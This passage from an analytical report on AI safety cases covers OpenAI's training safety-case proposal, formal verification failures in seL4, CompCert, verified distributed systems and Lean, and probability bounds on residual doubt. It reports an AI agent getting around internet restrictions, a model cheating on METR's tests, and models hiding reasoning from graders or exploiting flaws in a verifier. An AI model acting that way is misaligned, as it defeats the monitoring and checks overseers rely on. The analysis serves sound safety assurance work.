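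Feakins and colleagues also think that AI safety cases neglect hazards. A safety engineer normally begins by listing the possible sources of harm, then removes those that can be removed and reduces the risk from the rest. Someone has to take responsibility for whatever risk remains. AI safety cases usually start instead with a few dangerous capabilities and a catastrophe they might cause. Feakins and colleagues say it is unclear whether, under this approach, a model whose developers specified its goal wrongly counts as a hazard from the start, or only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage.

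Their more specific criticism of the cyber template is that its claim about novel attacks leads straight to evidence, with no argument in between. This gap matters because a reviewer who reads that the developer has a monitoring system and an emergency plan still needs a reason to believe that these would work quickly enough.

The Hugging Face incident supports the complaint about timing, since a safety case that covers only release would have come too late to prevent it. An engineer who had listed the hazards at the design stage could have added a vent to the factory's tank, which supports the complaint about hazards.

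The York approach would still need a lot of testing. In one of their examples, a developer cannot remove everything about dangerous weapons from a model's training data, so the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and then adds further protections. A reviewer could see from records of these decisions that the developer had thought about the hazard, but the developer would still have to test whether the model actually refuses, with all the assumptions that testing involves. Goemans and colleagues had also acknowledged that their template covered only release, and that training decisions would need assurance too.

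### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases during training

OpenAI has since proposed to start earlier. In September 2026 it paused training of its most capable models after an AI agent got around restrictions on internet access. Days later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because models develop new and complex behaviour at each level of capability.

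The proposal covers technical safeguards, management and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the technical measures:

- Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating.
- They should track how often models recognise tests, and set limits that block further progress.
- The automated systems that mark a model's work should not see its chain of thought, so that the model does not learn to hide its reasoning from them.
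- Developers should keep records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.

Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. A run would also pause automatically if nobody responded in time to a serious safety alert.

Tracking whether models recognise tests directly addresses one of the assumptions that evaluations leave unverified. It will work only if the recognition is observable, and Astra's greater control over its written reasoning may make that less likely. The proposal also doesn't cover internal or external deployment.

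OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a wider system. The company says it has introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use and again before release. Training now takes place without live internet access. That protection depends less on what testers have learned about the model's intentions, since a model with no connection cannot attack an outside company over the internet, whatever it intends. Somebody still has to show that the connection is cut. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out, but their failure would be weak evidence if they did not try hard.

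The reviews described so far take place mainly inside OpenAI, overseen by a board committee. thezvi doubted that the September proposal would be enough, but thought that carrying it out fully would put the industry "miles ahead of where we are today". A regulator would also want a way to decide when a developer must submit a new safety case. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, OpenAI wants companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's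 published values, which come from the company's internal code.

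## What formal proofs have left unverified in practice

Formal proofs also depend on unproved assumptions. The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what people take it to mean, including the specification, the model, the proof checker, the compiler and the hardware. Researchers have spent years trying to break verified software and have recorded which parts of the trusted base fail. Their records cover kernels, compilers and drones, not AI models, but a GS AI proof would depend on many of the same things.

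### What the seL4 proof assumes

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the computer. It has about 10,000 lines of C code. The proof that this code meets its specification takes about 480,000 lines in Isabelle, the program that Nemouchi and colleagues used for the Tokeneer door. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years and proving it correct took eleven more. The team also proved that, in suitable configurations, seL4 keeps programs in separate compartments from interfering with one another.

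The developers publish a list of what they take for granted, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

| Assumption | Why it lies outside the proof |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | The main proof is about C, but about 340 lines of the ARM version are in assembly language, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel and for controlling hardware directly |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | A proof can describe a chip but cannot inspect one, and the chip might be faulty, overheated or tampered with |
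| The kernel manages the processor's caches and address-translation buffers correctly | The model leaves out these stores of recently used data |
| The boot code is correct | The proof begins once the kernel is in memory and in a consistent initial state, which leaves out about 1,200 lines |
| Memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs | The developers proved a list of conditions that should ensure this, but no machine checked that the list is complete |
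| No other device misuses direct memory access (DMA) | Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, and the model does not include them |
| Secrets leak only through channels in the model | The confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing, such as how long an operation takes |

The assumption about DMA shows how a correct proof can fail to protect a computer. Suppose a faulty driver makes a network card write incoming data to the memory where the kernel keeps its own records. The card overwrites those records without running any of the code that the proof covers. To rule this out, engineers have to leave out devices that use DMA or verify their drivers too.

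Isabelle makes it hard to overlook an assumption within the C code. According to *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the seL4 forum, the overall proof fails unless everything the kernel can call has either a proof or an explicit assumption. Isabelle does not check the list of hardware assumptions for omissions in this way. For the behaviour of memory, the developers write that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions". The factory owner also had no such check when listing everything that could change the pressure in the tank.

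Some of these assumptions exist only because nobody has finished the work of verifying them. The original paper, *seL4*, also assumed that the compiler was correct. On some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the compiled program matches the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. The developers believe that engineers could eventually verify the assembly code, boot code and cache handling too, but they accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and need validating by other means.

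seL4's developers also assume that Isabelle checks the proof correctly, though they consider this much less likely to cause problems than anything in the table. The specification can still fall short of what users expect of the kernel, and the developers warn on seL4's website that some of those expectations may not be covered by any proved property.

### Memory that changes without a write

The assumption that hardware works correctly can fail even when nobody has damaged the hardware. Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program rapidly and repeatedly reads the same rows, cells in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to flip a stored bit. Engineers call this a memory-disturbance fault, or Rowhammer. An attacker may be able to cause one with a program that only reads memory it has permission to read.

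A software proof normally assumes that a location in memory keeps its value until some instruction writes to it. The induction for a kernel, like the one for Tokeneer, also assumes that nothing breaks the invariants between operations. A disturbance fault can change a value without a write and break those invariants, even when every operation behaves as the proof says.

Suppose the controller for the factory's tank stores its filling limit of 9.3 bar as the number 93, in tenths of a bar. In binary this is 01011101. If the third digit from the left flips from 0 to 1, the number becomes 125, and the controller will fill the tank to 12.5 bar. The proof no longer applies, because it was about a controller with a limit of 9.3 bar.

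seL4's developers make the same point about cosmic rays, which can also change memory at random. They add that traditional tests do not help against cosmic rays either. This is fair, because a program that passed every test yesterday can fail today if a bit has flipped since. Rowhammer is more troubling in one respect, since an attacker can cause it on purpose. But engineers can test for it on the chips they plan to use, by reading rows rapidly and looking for flipped bits, and they can choose memory that detects and corrects many errors. These measures support the hardware assumption without changing the software proof.

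### The CompCert compiler

CompCert is a compiler that translates C into processor instructions. Its developers proved that the translated program does the same thing as the original.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They used Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs that each have only one correct meaning. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared a number summarising each version's final state. If one compiler's number differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong, so they didn't need to know the right answer in advance. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

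CompCert's faults were all at the edges of its proof:

- Six bugs in the unverified front end, which reads and interprets the C program, produced wrong code. In one case, the compiled program gave "false" when asked whether −1 is at most a number that could only be 0 or 1.
- Two bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. One type of instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, which cannot go below −32,768. The model left out this limit, so CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. The next tool in the chain rejected it, so the mistake did not end up in a running program.
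- A handful of other bugs made CompCert crash.

Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in the verified middle part of CompCert, which rewrites programs to make them faster. They found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. Too little testing is unlikely to explain the difference, since they designed their testing tool, Csmith, mainly to find bugs in that part of a compiler and spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert. But Csmith left out some features of C, including floating-point numbers and recursion, so the tests covered less of the language than the proof does.

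Partly in response to the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part of the compiler to include the rules for converting between types of number, where the front end had contained faults.

### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of data on several computers, and the copies have to stay consistent even when a computer crashes or a message is lost. The protocols for this are hard to implement correctly. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes whose developers had proved that the systems followed such protocols, and found 16 bugs.

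| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the theorem prover had crashed |
| Shim layer, the mostly unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk |
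| Protocols | 0 | None |

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the code's surroundings. Chapar's algorithm, for example, relied on a network that never duplicates messages, but the programmers used a connection that sometimes does. A duplicated message could overwrite newer data with older data. The tank's proof failed for a similar reason.

One of the 11 bugs was in code that a tool had generated from a verified program. If one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the server trying to bring it up to date ran out of stack memory and crashed. The proof was correct for what the code would calculate, but it used a model with no limit on memory.

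The bugs in the tools could have done more damage, because they could let a faulty program pass verification. A program called NuBuild read the verifier's output to determine whether each file had passed. It stopped reading too early and missed a later message reporting that the prover had crashed. The IronFleet download included a prover that crashed every time, because its developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries. With both mistakes, NuBuild would approve any program, including one that asserted something false. Fonseca and colleagues found no serious bugs in the core of the verifier, which does the reasoning.

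The specification bugs would have let a faulty server pass verification, although they did not make the existing servers misbehave. IronFleet's code removes duplicate requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this off, the program still passed verification. The developers did not accept that this was a bug because they understood the promised kind of consistency differently, and a prover cannot settle that disagreement. The other specification bug was in one of Chapar's example programs, which was meant to check that a photo had arrived along with the post announcing it. The check repeated a condition that the program had just confirmed, so it could never fail.

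Fonseca and colleagues turned their experiment on IronFleet into a general method, which they call negative testing. A tool disables small pieces of a program at random and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification does not require whatever those pieces did. In three of IronFleet's functions, the tool needed on average between 18 and about 8,000 attempts to find a change that disabled the removal of duplicates and still passed. Developers could use the same method on a specification written by an AI system. A person would still have to decide whether the missing requirement matters, but could do so by looking at the damaged program's behavior, without reading formal logic.

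The testers found the other bugs by reading code and by using tools that duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and returned false errors from the operating system. The finished toolkit can detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

The researchers had also searched specifically for protocol bugs for more than eight months and found none. They then found 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in everyday use, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Three prototypes are also a small sample.

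Still, there is good reason to expect verified code to fail less often. A coding mistake in the shim layer is enough to cause a failure, whereas one in the verified part causes a failure only if a mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it.

### Proofs on military aircraft

The strongest test of verified software against human attackers comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In 2012 it began the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which paid for new software for several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A red team of professional hackers attacked the vehicles before and after the developers replaced the software.

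In the first round, the red team had six weeks with the original quadcopter. They took it over in flight by telling it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer.

The developers rewrote most of the quadcopter's software in languages that rule out common errors. They proved that the software could not read or write memory improperly, would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and would eventually act on every valid message that reached it. The red team had another six weeks, with all the source code and design documents, and could not break in.

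In the next round, the developers ran the quadcopter's mission computer on seL4, with two separate compartments. One contained the code for communicating with the ground, and the other contained Linux and an unverified program that processed camera images. They set up the helicopter similarly. The red team began with full control of the Linux compartment, as if they had already broken in. After six weeks, they had not escaped from it or disrupted the flight of either aircraft. Fisher and colleagues describe a test in which the red team attacked from inside Linux while the quadcopter was in the air and destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

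These failed attacks are fairly strong evidence, because the same team had already broken into the original vehicles. But comparing the old quadcopter with the new one exaggerates what the proofs achieved, because the original had almost no security and the developers also changed its hardware and required messages to carry credentials. Ordinary engineering without proofs would have stopped some of the first attacks. The test of the Linux compartment is better evidence, because the attackers were trying to break the separation that seL4's developers had proved.

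The red team had more success later. Its leader, the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, concluded in Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) that the final vehicles had "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but that vulnerabilities remained. The report groups them under three headings:

- *Specification weaknesses.* The red team got an aircraft to violate its geofence, the boundary it was supposed to stay inside. They also made a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its developers had used a poor model of how quickly it could slow down.
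- *Communication weaknesses.* DARPA had decided early on to leave many aspects of secure communication out of the programme.
- *Misuse of the tools.* People who were not experts sometimes believed that a tool guaranteed more than it did, and built insecure systems as a result.

In the most instructive failure, an aircraft left its geofence. Fisher and colleagues report that the developers had proved the helicopter's geofencing software functionally correct, but Draper does not say which aircraft left, so it may have been the quadcopter. Either way, Draper blames a mismatch between the specification and what people intuitively wanted, and a proof that software meets its specification would not reveal that mismatch.

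The developers' public claims were stronger than this record supports. In August 2017, Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* quoted Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins as saying that the team had proofs that its systems contained no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. Draper's report, which listed remaining vulnerabilities, came out the following month. Cofer's claim could be true of the attacks the proofs covered, but someone deciding whether to buy the helicopter would probably not read it as limited to those attacks.

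The same confusion appears in coverage of a more recent project for the Air Force's Reaper drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* says that formal methods "eliminate the need for debugging". But in HACMS, the developers depended on the red team to find problems in each round, and DARPA (2025) itself credits the simulated attacks with identifying weaknesses and vulnerabilities.

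### Faults found in 2026

AI systems have made verified software much quicker to produce. Between February and April 2026, Kim Morrison, a developer of the proof assistant Lean, used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to build lean-zip, a library for compressing files. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) counts about 660 sessions with the tool over two months. The library's main theorem is that compressing any file smaller than one gibibyte (about a billion bytes) and then decompressing it gives back exactly the original.

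*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how Claude was in turn used to attack the library, with 105 million runs on generated inputs. The runs exposed no memory errors in the library's own code, but they did expose two problems outside the proofs. One was a bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The runtime was part of the trusted base. The other was a way to make the library stop working by overloading it, which affected a part of the library that nobody had verified.

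The theorem would also hold for a useless "compressor" that returned every file unchanged, provided the decompressor did the same. It covers only data that the library itself has compressed, so it does not rule out trouble when someone opens a malicious file from elsewhere. A reader who hears only that lean-zip is "proved correct" could easily assume that the theorem guarantees smaller files and safe handling of malicious ones, though neither omission is a fault in the proof.

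In July 2026, researchers found faults in Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs and is supposed to be the most trustworthy part of Lean. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of "false", from which any theorem follows in ordinary logic. The danger was limited, because the malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where there were already easier ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

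Six days later, Lean (2026) fixed another bug, which Ramana Kumar had discovered and which worked even against comparator. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but it had a different one, which its developers had only recently fixed. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs, so even a user who ran both checkers could have accepted a false theorem.

seL4's developers may still be right that the prover is the least of their worries. They wrote their own proofs, in a different system, and an honest author is unlikely to stumble on a flaw like these by accident. GS AI is in a different position, because its proofs may come from AI systems that nobody trusts. The argument that nobody has to trust whoever found a proof depends on a checker that holds up against a deliberate attack, and for a time in July 2026 Lean's did not.

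### Where the failures fall

The formalisation pattern separates the claim that the model satisfies the formal requirement from the two claims about validity. The faults can be sorted in the same way, with two extra groups for faulty tools and for code that no proof covered:

| What was wrong | Examples |
|---|---|
| The formal model did not match the real thing | CompCert's PowerPC instructions, Chapar's network, the ground vehicle's brakes |
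| The formal requirement did not capture what people wanted | IronFleet's duplicate requests, the photo check, the geofence |
| The tools approved something they should have rejected | NuBuild, Lean's kernel |
| No proof covered the code | CompCert's front end, most of the shim layer, Lean's runtime |

In none of these cases was a valid proof wrong about its own model, but that is true by definition. If a working checker accepts a proof, the theorem holds in the model, so any failure must come from somewhere else.

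The better evidence for proofs is that testers found no bugs in verified code where similar unverified code often fails. Csmith found middle-end bugs in every compiler it tested except CompCert, and all four of the unverified distributed systems had protocol bugs. In both studies, the testers searched the verified parts thoroughly.

Testing found faults that the proofs missed because it used the real system and did not depend on the prover's model of the surroundings. A random program exposed the missing limit in the PowerPC model without anyone having to suspect the model first. But testers need a way to recognise a failure. With Csmith, they could compare the compiler against others, and the red team could see an aircraft cross its boundary. IronFleet's missing requirement was harder to find because the servers behaved correctly, and testers had to break the program deliberately to notice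 that the specification allowed the broken version.

A proof can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Fonseca and colleagues' toolkit tests only the parts around the verified code, such as the specification and the shim layer, which typically come to a few hundred lines, few enough for testers to examine closely. A GS AI system would be harder to test because the unproved part would include a world model, which could be far larger than a shim layer if the system affects people in many different ways.

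## How much confidence a proof can add

Experience with verified software suggests that a proof makes failures rarer in the part it covers but does little to make the surrounding assumptions more reliable. A short calculation shows how much confidence this can add to the whole safety case.

### Risk under the assumptions and doubt about them

Let A be the statement that every assumption in a safety case is true. Harm can happen when A is true or when A is false, so its total probability is:

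P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A)

Here P(harm | A) means the probability of harm if A is true. Reviewers seldom know how likely harm is once an assumption has failed, so a cautious reviewer treats it as certain. P(A) cannot be more than 1 either. Replacing both by 1 gives a simpler upper bound:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | A) + P(not A)

The bound is the risk if the assumptions, A, are true plus the probability that they are false. A proof that no harm occurs when A is true reduces the first term to zero but doesn't change the second, because a proof doesn't establish its own assumptions.

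The figures in this table are invented. Both owners start with a bound of 0.051, but one mainly doubts the assumptions and the other mainly doubts how the system behaves.

| Evidence | Owner who doubts the assumptions | Owner who doubts the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.001 + 0.05 = 0.051 | 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.051 |
| A proof under the same assumptions | 0 + 0.05 = 0.05 | 0 + 0.001 = 0.001 |
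| Tests, with half the doubt about the assumptions | 0.001 + 0.025 = 0.026 | 0.05 + 0.0005 = 0.0505 |

A perfect proof lowers the bound by 2 percent for the owner who doubts the assumptions and by 98 percent for the owner who doubts the behaviour. Halving the doubt about the assumptions lowers the first owner's bound by almost half but hardly changes the second's.

A proof therefore adds the most confidence when people understand a system's surroundings well but cannot test its behaviour thoroughly. Compilers such as CompCert are good candidates, because published manuals describe the programming language and the processor in detail, but nobody can test a compiler on every program. The factory's tank was a poor candidate at first, because its network was simple and worked correctly, and the danger came from a model that left out heat.

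A proof cannot reduce doubt about its assumptions, but writing one sometimes can. The Tokeneer researchers would not have discovered that their model's clock never advanced if they hadn't tried to prove something about the time.

The bound also shows how hard it is to support very strict targets. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative objective was an annual chance of catastrophe below one in ten million. To meet it with this bound, a developer would need combined doubt about the assumptions below one in ten million, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could justify that. The solution is to make harm unlikely even when an assumption fails. Suppose the tank has a relief valve that stops 99 of every 100 dangerous rises in pressure, whatever their cause. The valve divides both parts of the bound by a hundred, lowering it from 0.051 to 0.00051, which neither owner could reach with a proof alone.

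### When proofs and tests rest on different assumptions

The table assumes that the tests and the proof have the same assumptions, which is seldom true. Tests on the real tank rely on conditions in use resembling those in the test, while the proof relies on the model allowing for everything the tank can do.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reviewer has a doubt of 0.03 about the tests' assumptions and 0.05 about the proof's. The tests alone give a bound of 0.001 + 0.03, or 0.031, and the proof alone gives 0.05. Replacing the tests with the proof therefore weakens the case, even if the proof has no mistake in it.

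An owner who keeps both does much better. If the proof's assumptions are true, no harm occurs. If they are false but the tests' assumptions are true, the measured risk of 0.001 still applies. The reviewer has to assume the worst only if both sets of assumptions are false, so the bound is:

P(harm) ≤ 0.001 + P(both sets of assumptions are false)

If the two sets fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.03 × 0.05, or 0.0015, and the total is 0.0025, about a twelfth of the bound from the tests alone.

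Independence is a strong condition, however. An engineer who tests the tank in a cool building may also leave temperature out of the model. The same oversight then undermines both the tests and the proof. The chance that both sets are false could be as high as 0.03, in which case the proof adds nothing to the tests.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, take a formula for this from Assurance 2.0. If an owner already has evidence e₁ for a claim c, further evidence e₂ multiplies the confidence in c by:

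P(e₂ | c and e₁) / P(e₂ | e₁)

The ratio is large when e₂ would be unlikely if the claim were false. After tests in a cool building, a proof that ignores heat does not add much confidence, because an unsafe tank could easily have one too. A clean record from a hot summer would add more, because an unsafe tank would be less likely to have one.

### Model errors that build up over time

Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same reasoning to n steps. If the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, their lower bound on real-world safety is (1 − ε)^n. The proof removes the risk under the assumptions, leaving the chance that the model fails at some step.

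Even small errors accumulate. With ε at one in ten thousand, the guarantee is about 0.90 after 1,000 steps and about 0.37 after 10,000.

Multiplying the steps together requires an assumption about successive errors, which Dalrymple and colleagues do not spell out in what they call a very simple example. However long the model has been right so far, its chance of being wrong at the next step must still be at most ε. Independent errors satisfy this condition, but other patterns give different results for the same ε of 0.0001:

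| Steps | All errors come together | Errors are independent | No two errors occur in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.9999 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.368 | 0 |

Errors can all occur together. For example, if there is a one in ten thousand chance that the engineer used the wrong gas law, the model is wrong at every step or at none, and a longer run adds no risk. At the other extreme, suppose the battery in the pressure gauge is certain to run out during one of the next 10,000 minutes, with each minute equally likely. The model has only a 0.0001 probability of being wrong in any given minute, but it is certain to be wrong at some point in the 10,000. A reviewer who knows the error rate at each step, but not how errors are related, can rely on no more than a 1 − nε probability that the model is right throughout, as shown in the right-hand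 column.

An engineer also has to estimate ε. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 30,000 steps without a model error to be 95 percent confident that ε is at most 0.0001. At the tank's one-minute steps, that is three weeks. But a 99 percent guarantee over a year requires an ε of about one in 53 million, which would take 300 years to support by observation alone. An owner who turns to proof because testing takes too long can face the same delay in validating the model.

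Shorter guarantees alone do not avoid the problem. If the owner renews the guarantee every 100 steps, each period has a 99 percent chance of being safe, but the chance that 100 periods in a row are safe is still about 37 percent. Renewal helps only if the check between periods can detect that the model has gone wrong, or if new measurements make the model more accurate.

An AI system that plans well may also raise ε. Some errors in a model make a plan look better than it is, and a system that searches for the best plan is more likely to choose such a plan. The factory's network learned to fill the tank cheaply, so it keeps the tank nearly full, which is when ignoring heat is dangerous. At 5 bar the same mistake would have done no harm. An engineer who estimates ε from a half-empty tank will therefore underestimate it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar warning about specifications. A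 measurable stand-in for harm may follow real harm closely in normal use, but diverge from it once a system optimises for the stand-in.

### A tested system with a possibly perfect backup

When two protections must both fail before anyone is hurt, engineers can sometimes multiply a small doubt about one by a small doubt about the other to get an even smaller doubt about the pair. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out when this multiplication is justified.

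The problem came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system is software with about 100,000 lines of code, and its target was at most one failure per thousand demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

Two ordinary systems that each fail once in a thousand demands can be expected to fail together more often than once in a million, the figure given by multiplying their rates. Some demands are harder than others, and the two systems tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose that 1 percent of demands are hard, that each system independently fails on a tenth of those, and that neither fails on the rest. Each system then fails once in a thousand demands, but both fail together once in ten thousand (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), a hundred times as often as multiplying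 their overall failure rates suggests.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this by asking how likely the simple system is to be imperfect, instead of how often it fails. A perfect system, in their sense, never fails to shut down the reactor when it should, however long it runs. Let p be the chance that the complex system fails on a given demand, and q the chance that the simple system is imperfect. The argument then runs:

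1. The pair can fail only if the complex system fails on this demand and the simple system is imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does.
3. Imperfection is a fixed fact about the simple system's design, so learning of it would not change the chance that the complex system fails on this particular demand.
4. The chance that the pair fails is therefore at most p × q.

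With p at one in a thousand and q at one in a hundred, the result is one in 100,000.

A proof is good evidence that q is small. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a system with a valid proof may still be imperfect, because the specification may be flawed or the people who checked the system may have used faulty tools. They think it is credible that q is between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand for a simple, thoroughly analysed system.

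The four steps treat p and q as known, but assessors have to judge them, and their judgements may be linked. An assessor who sees the complex system fail a test may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, and then trust the simple system less as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for mistakes that would defeat both systems at once:

P(failure) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p × q

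They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. With the earlier values of p and q, the total is about two in 100,000. If better engineering then reduces p and q to one in 10,000 each, their product falls to one in 100 million, but the total is still just above one in 100,000 because C has not changed.

C has the same role as the doubt about the assumptions in the simpler bound. According to Littlewood and Rushby, British assessors often refuse to accept that any system has a failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, because they always keep some doubt about such shared mistakes. A better proof may earn a developer no credit beyond that point.

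### An AI system that works against its verifier

A gatekeeper has a similar structure. The AI system is the complex channel, and the verifier that checks its output is the simple one. If the same multiplication applies here, a developer can combine a modest test record with a modest claim about the verifier and reach a very low risk estimate.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues stress in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that the product can be used only in special cases, where one channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect. A proof checker of a few hundred lines could meet that condition, but a gatekeeper's verdict also depends on a world model and a specification, which may be long and complex.

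Littlewood and Rushby make the same distinction for aircraft monitors. The monitor may be perfect, but the property it checks is a model of some event in the world, and that model may fit some occasions better than others. In 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor designed on the assumption that the aircraft could not roll faster than 40 degrees a second had classified the data as faulty and triggered a reset, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor did what its designers had specified, so a proof of its correctness would not have helped. For a gatekeeper, errors of this kind in the world model belong in C, outside the product.

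The multiplication is also harder to justify if the AI system is capable enough to look for flaws in the verifier. A nuclear protection system doesn't search for weaknesses in the system it is paired with, but an AI system might, either because it has aims of its own or simply because its training rewarded whatever the verifier approved.

The worst-case assumption in step 2 already covers part of this problem. Suppose an AI system attempts something harmful in one output in a thousand, and directs every attempt at a flaw in the verifier. The risk is still at most p × q, because the argument does not assume that an imperfect verifier catches anything. But if the AI system attempts harm more often because a flaw exists, learning that the verifier is imperfect would change the chance that the AI system fails, and step 3 would be false.

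Suppose that q is 0.01, and that an AI system facing a perfect verifier produces a harmful output one time in a thousand. Suppose also that if the verifier has a flaw, the system finds it during training and exploits it in half its outputs. The risk is then 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, which is 500 times the product of the two rates, 0.00001. If the system exploits the flaw every time, the risk equals q, and the system's good record in tests does not reduce it.

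This worry is realistic because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests. Adding a second checker is not enough, because an attacker can design one output to defeat both, as Kumar did with two of Lean's checkers.

A developer could still justify the multiplication by replacing p with the rate at which the AI system exploits flaws in the verifier. To measure that rate, testers would plant flaws in copies of the verifier, train or run the system against them, and record how often it exploits them. These tests would share the weaknesses of other evaluations, since the system might recognise a planted flaw as a test or find the real flaw easier to exploit. Until someone has such measurements, a cautious regulator should use q alone and give no credit for the system's good behaviour.

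### The doubts that remain

All these calculations need a figure for the doubt about the assumptions, and that doubt has several sources. Barrett and colleagues examine them by applying Assurance 2.0 to part of Goemans and colleagues' inability argument for cyberattacks. They take three categories of residual doubt from Bloomfield and Rushby and tentatively add a fourth, contextual doubt, because they suspect the original three may not cover advanced AI. The tank examples are new.

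| Kind of doubt | What it concerns | Example from the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness doubt | Whether the reasoning in the case is logically coherent | Nobody has claimed that the listed causes of rising pressure are the only ones |
| Evidential doubt | Whether the evidence is good enough, including small faults that affect many items at once | The same slightly inaccurate gauge produced all the test records |
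| Interior doubt | Whether a logically valid step is also sound in this setting | The engineer calculates the pressure from a gas law that fits this gas badly |
| Contextual doubt | Whether outside conditions that the developer cannot control will stay as expected | A neighbour builds a furnace against the factory wall |

None of the four examples would show up as an error in the tank's proof.

Under Assurance 2.0, someone has to assess the risk from each residual doubt and accept it. Barrett and colleagues found that this is especially difficult for new kinds of cyberattack. The inability template relies on monitoring after release to deal with them, but the monitoring may also miss an attack, which is another residual doubt. To assess it, an expert would need to know how likely the unknown attack is and how much damage it would do. Barrett and colleagues suggest more emphasis on resilience,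 of which the relief valve is a simple example, so that an argument depends less on foreseeing the attack.

### The case against a single number

A regulator might want the developer to combine all these doubts into one figure for the whole safety case. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small fragment of a safety case, which supports the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. They needed seven probabilities, three for claims backed by evidence and four for side claims.

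Barrett and colleagues combined the probabilities in two ways. The product method multiplies them, which assumes that the claims are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the chance that each claim is false and subtracts the total from 1. The result is always a valid lower bound, but it is exact only if no two claims can be false at once, though Barrett and colleagues call it exact for independent claims. The same two calculations give (1 − ε)^n and 1 − nε for errors in a world model.

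With illustrative probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, the product method gave a confidence of about 0.17. The sum of doubts gave a negative number, which Barrett and colleagues rounded up to zero. A confidence of 0.95 in this one fragment would require each of the seven probabilities to be about 0.993.

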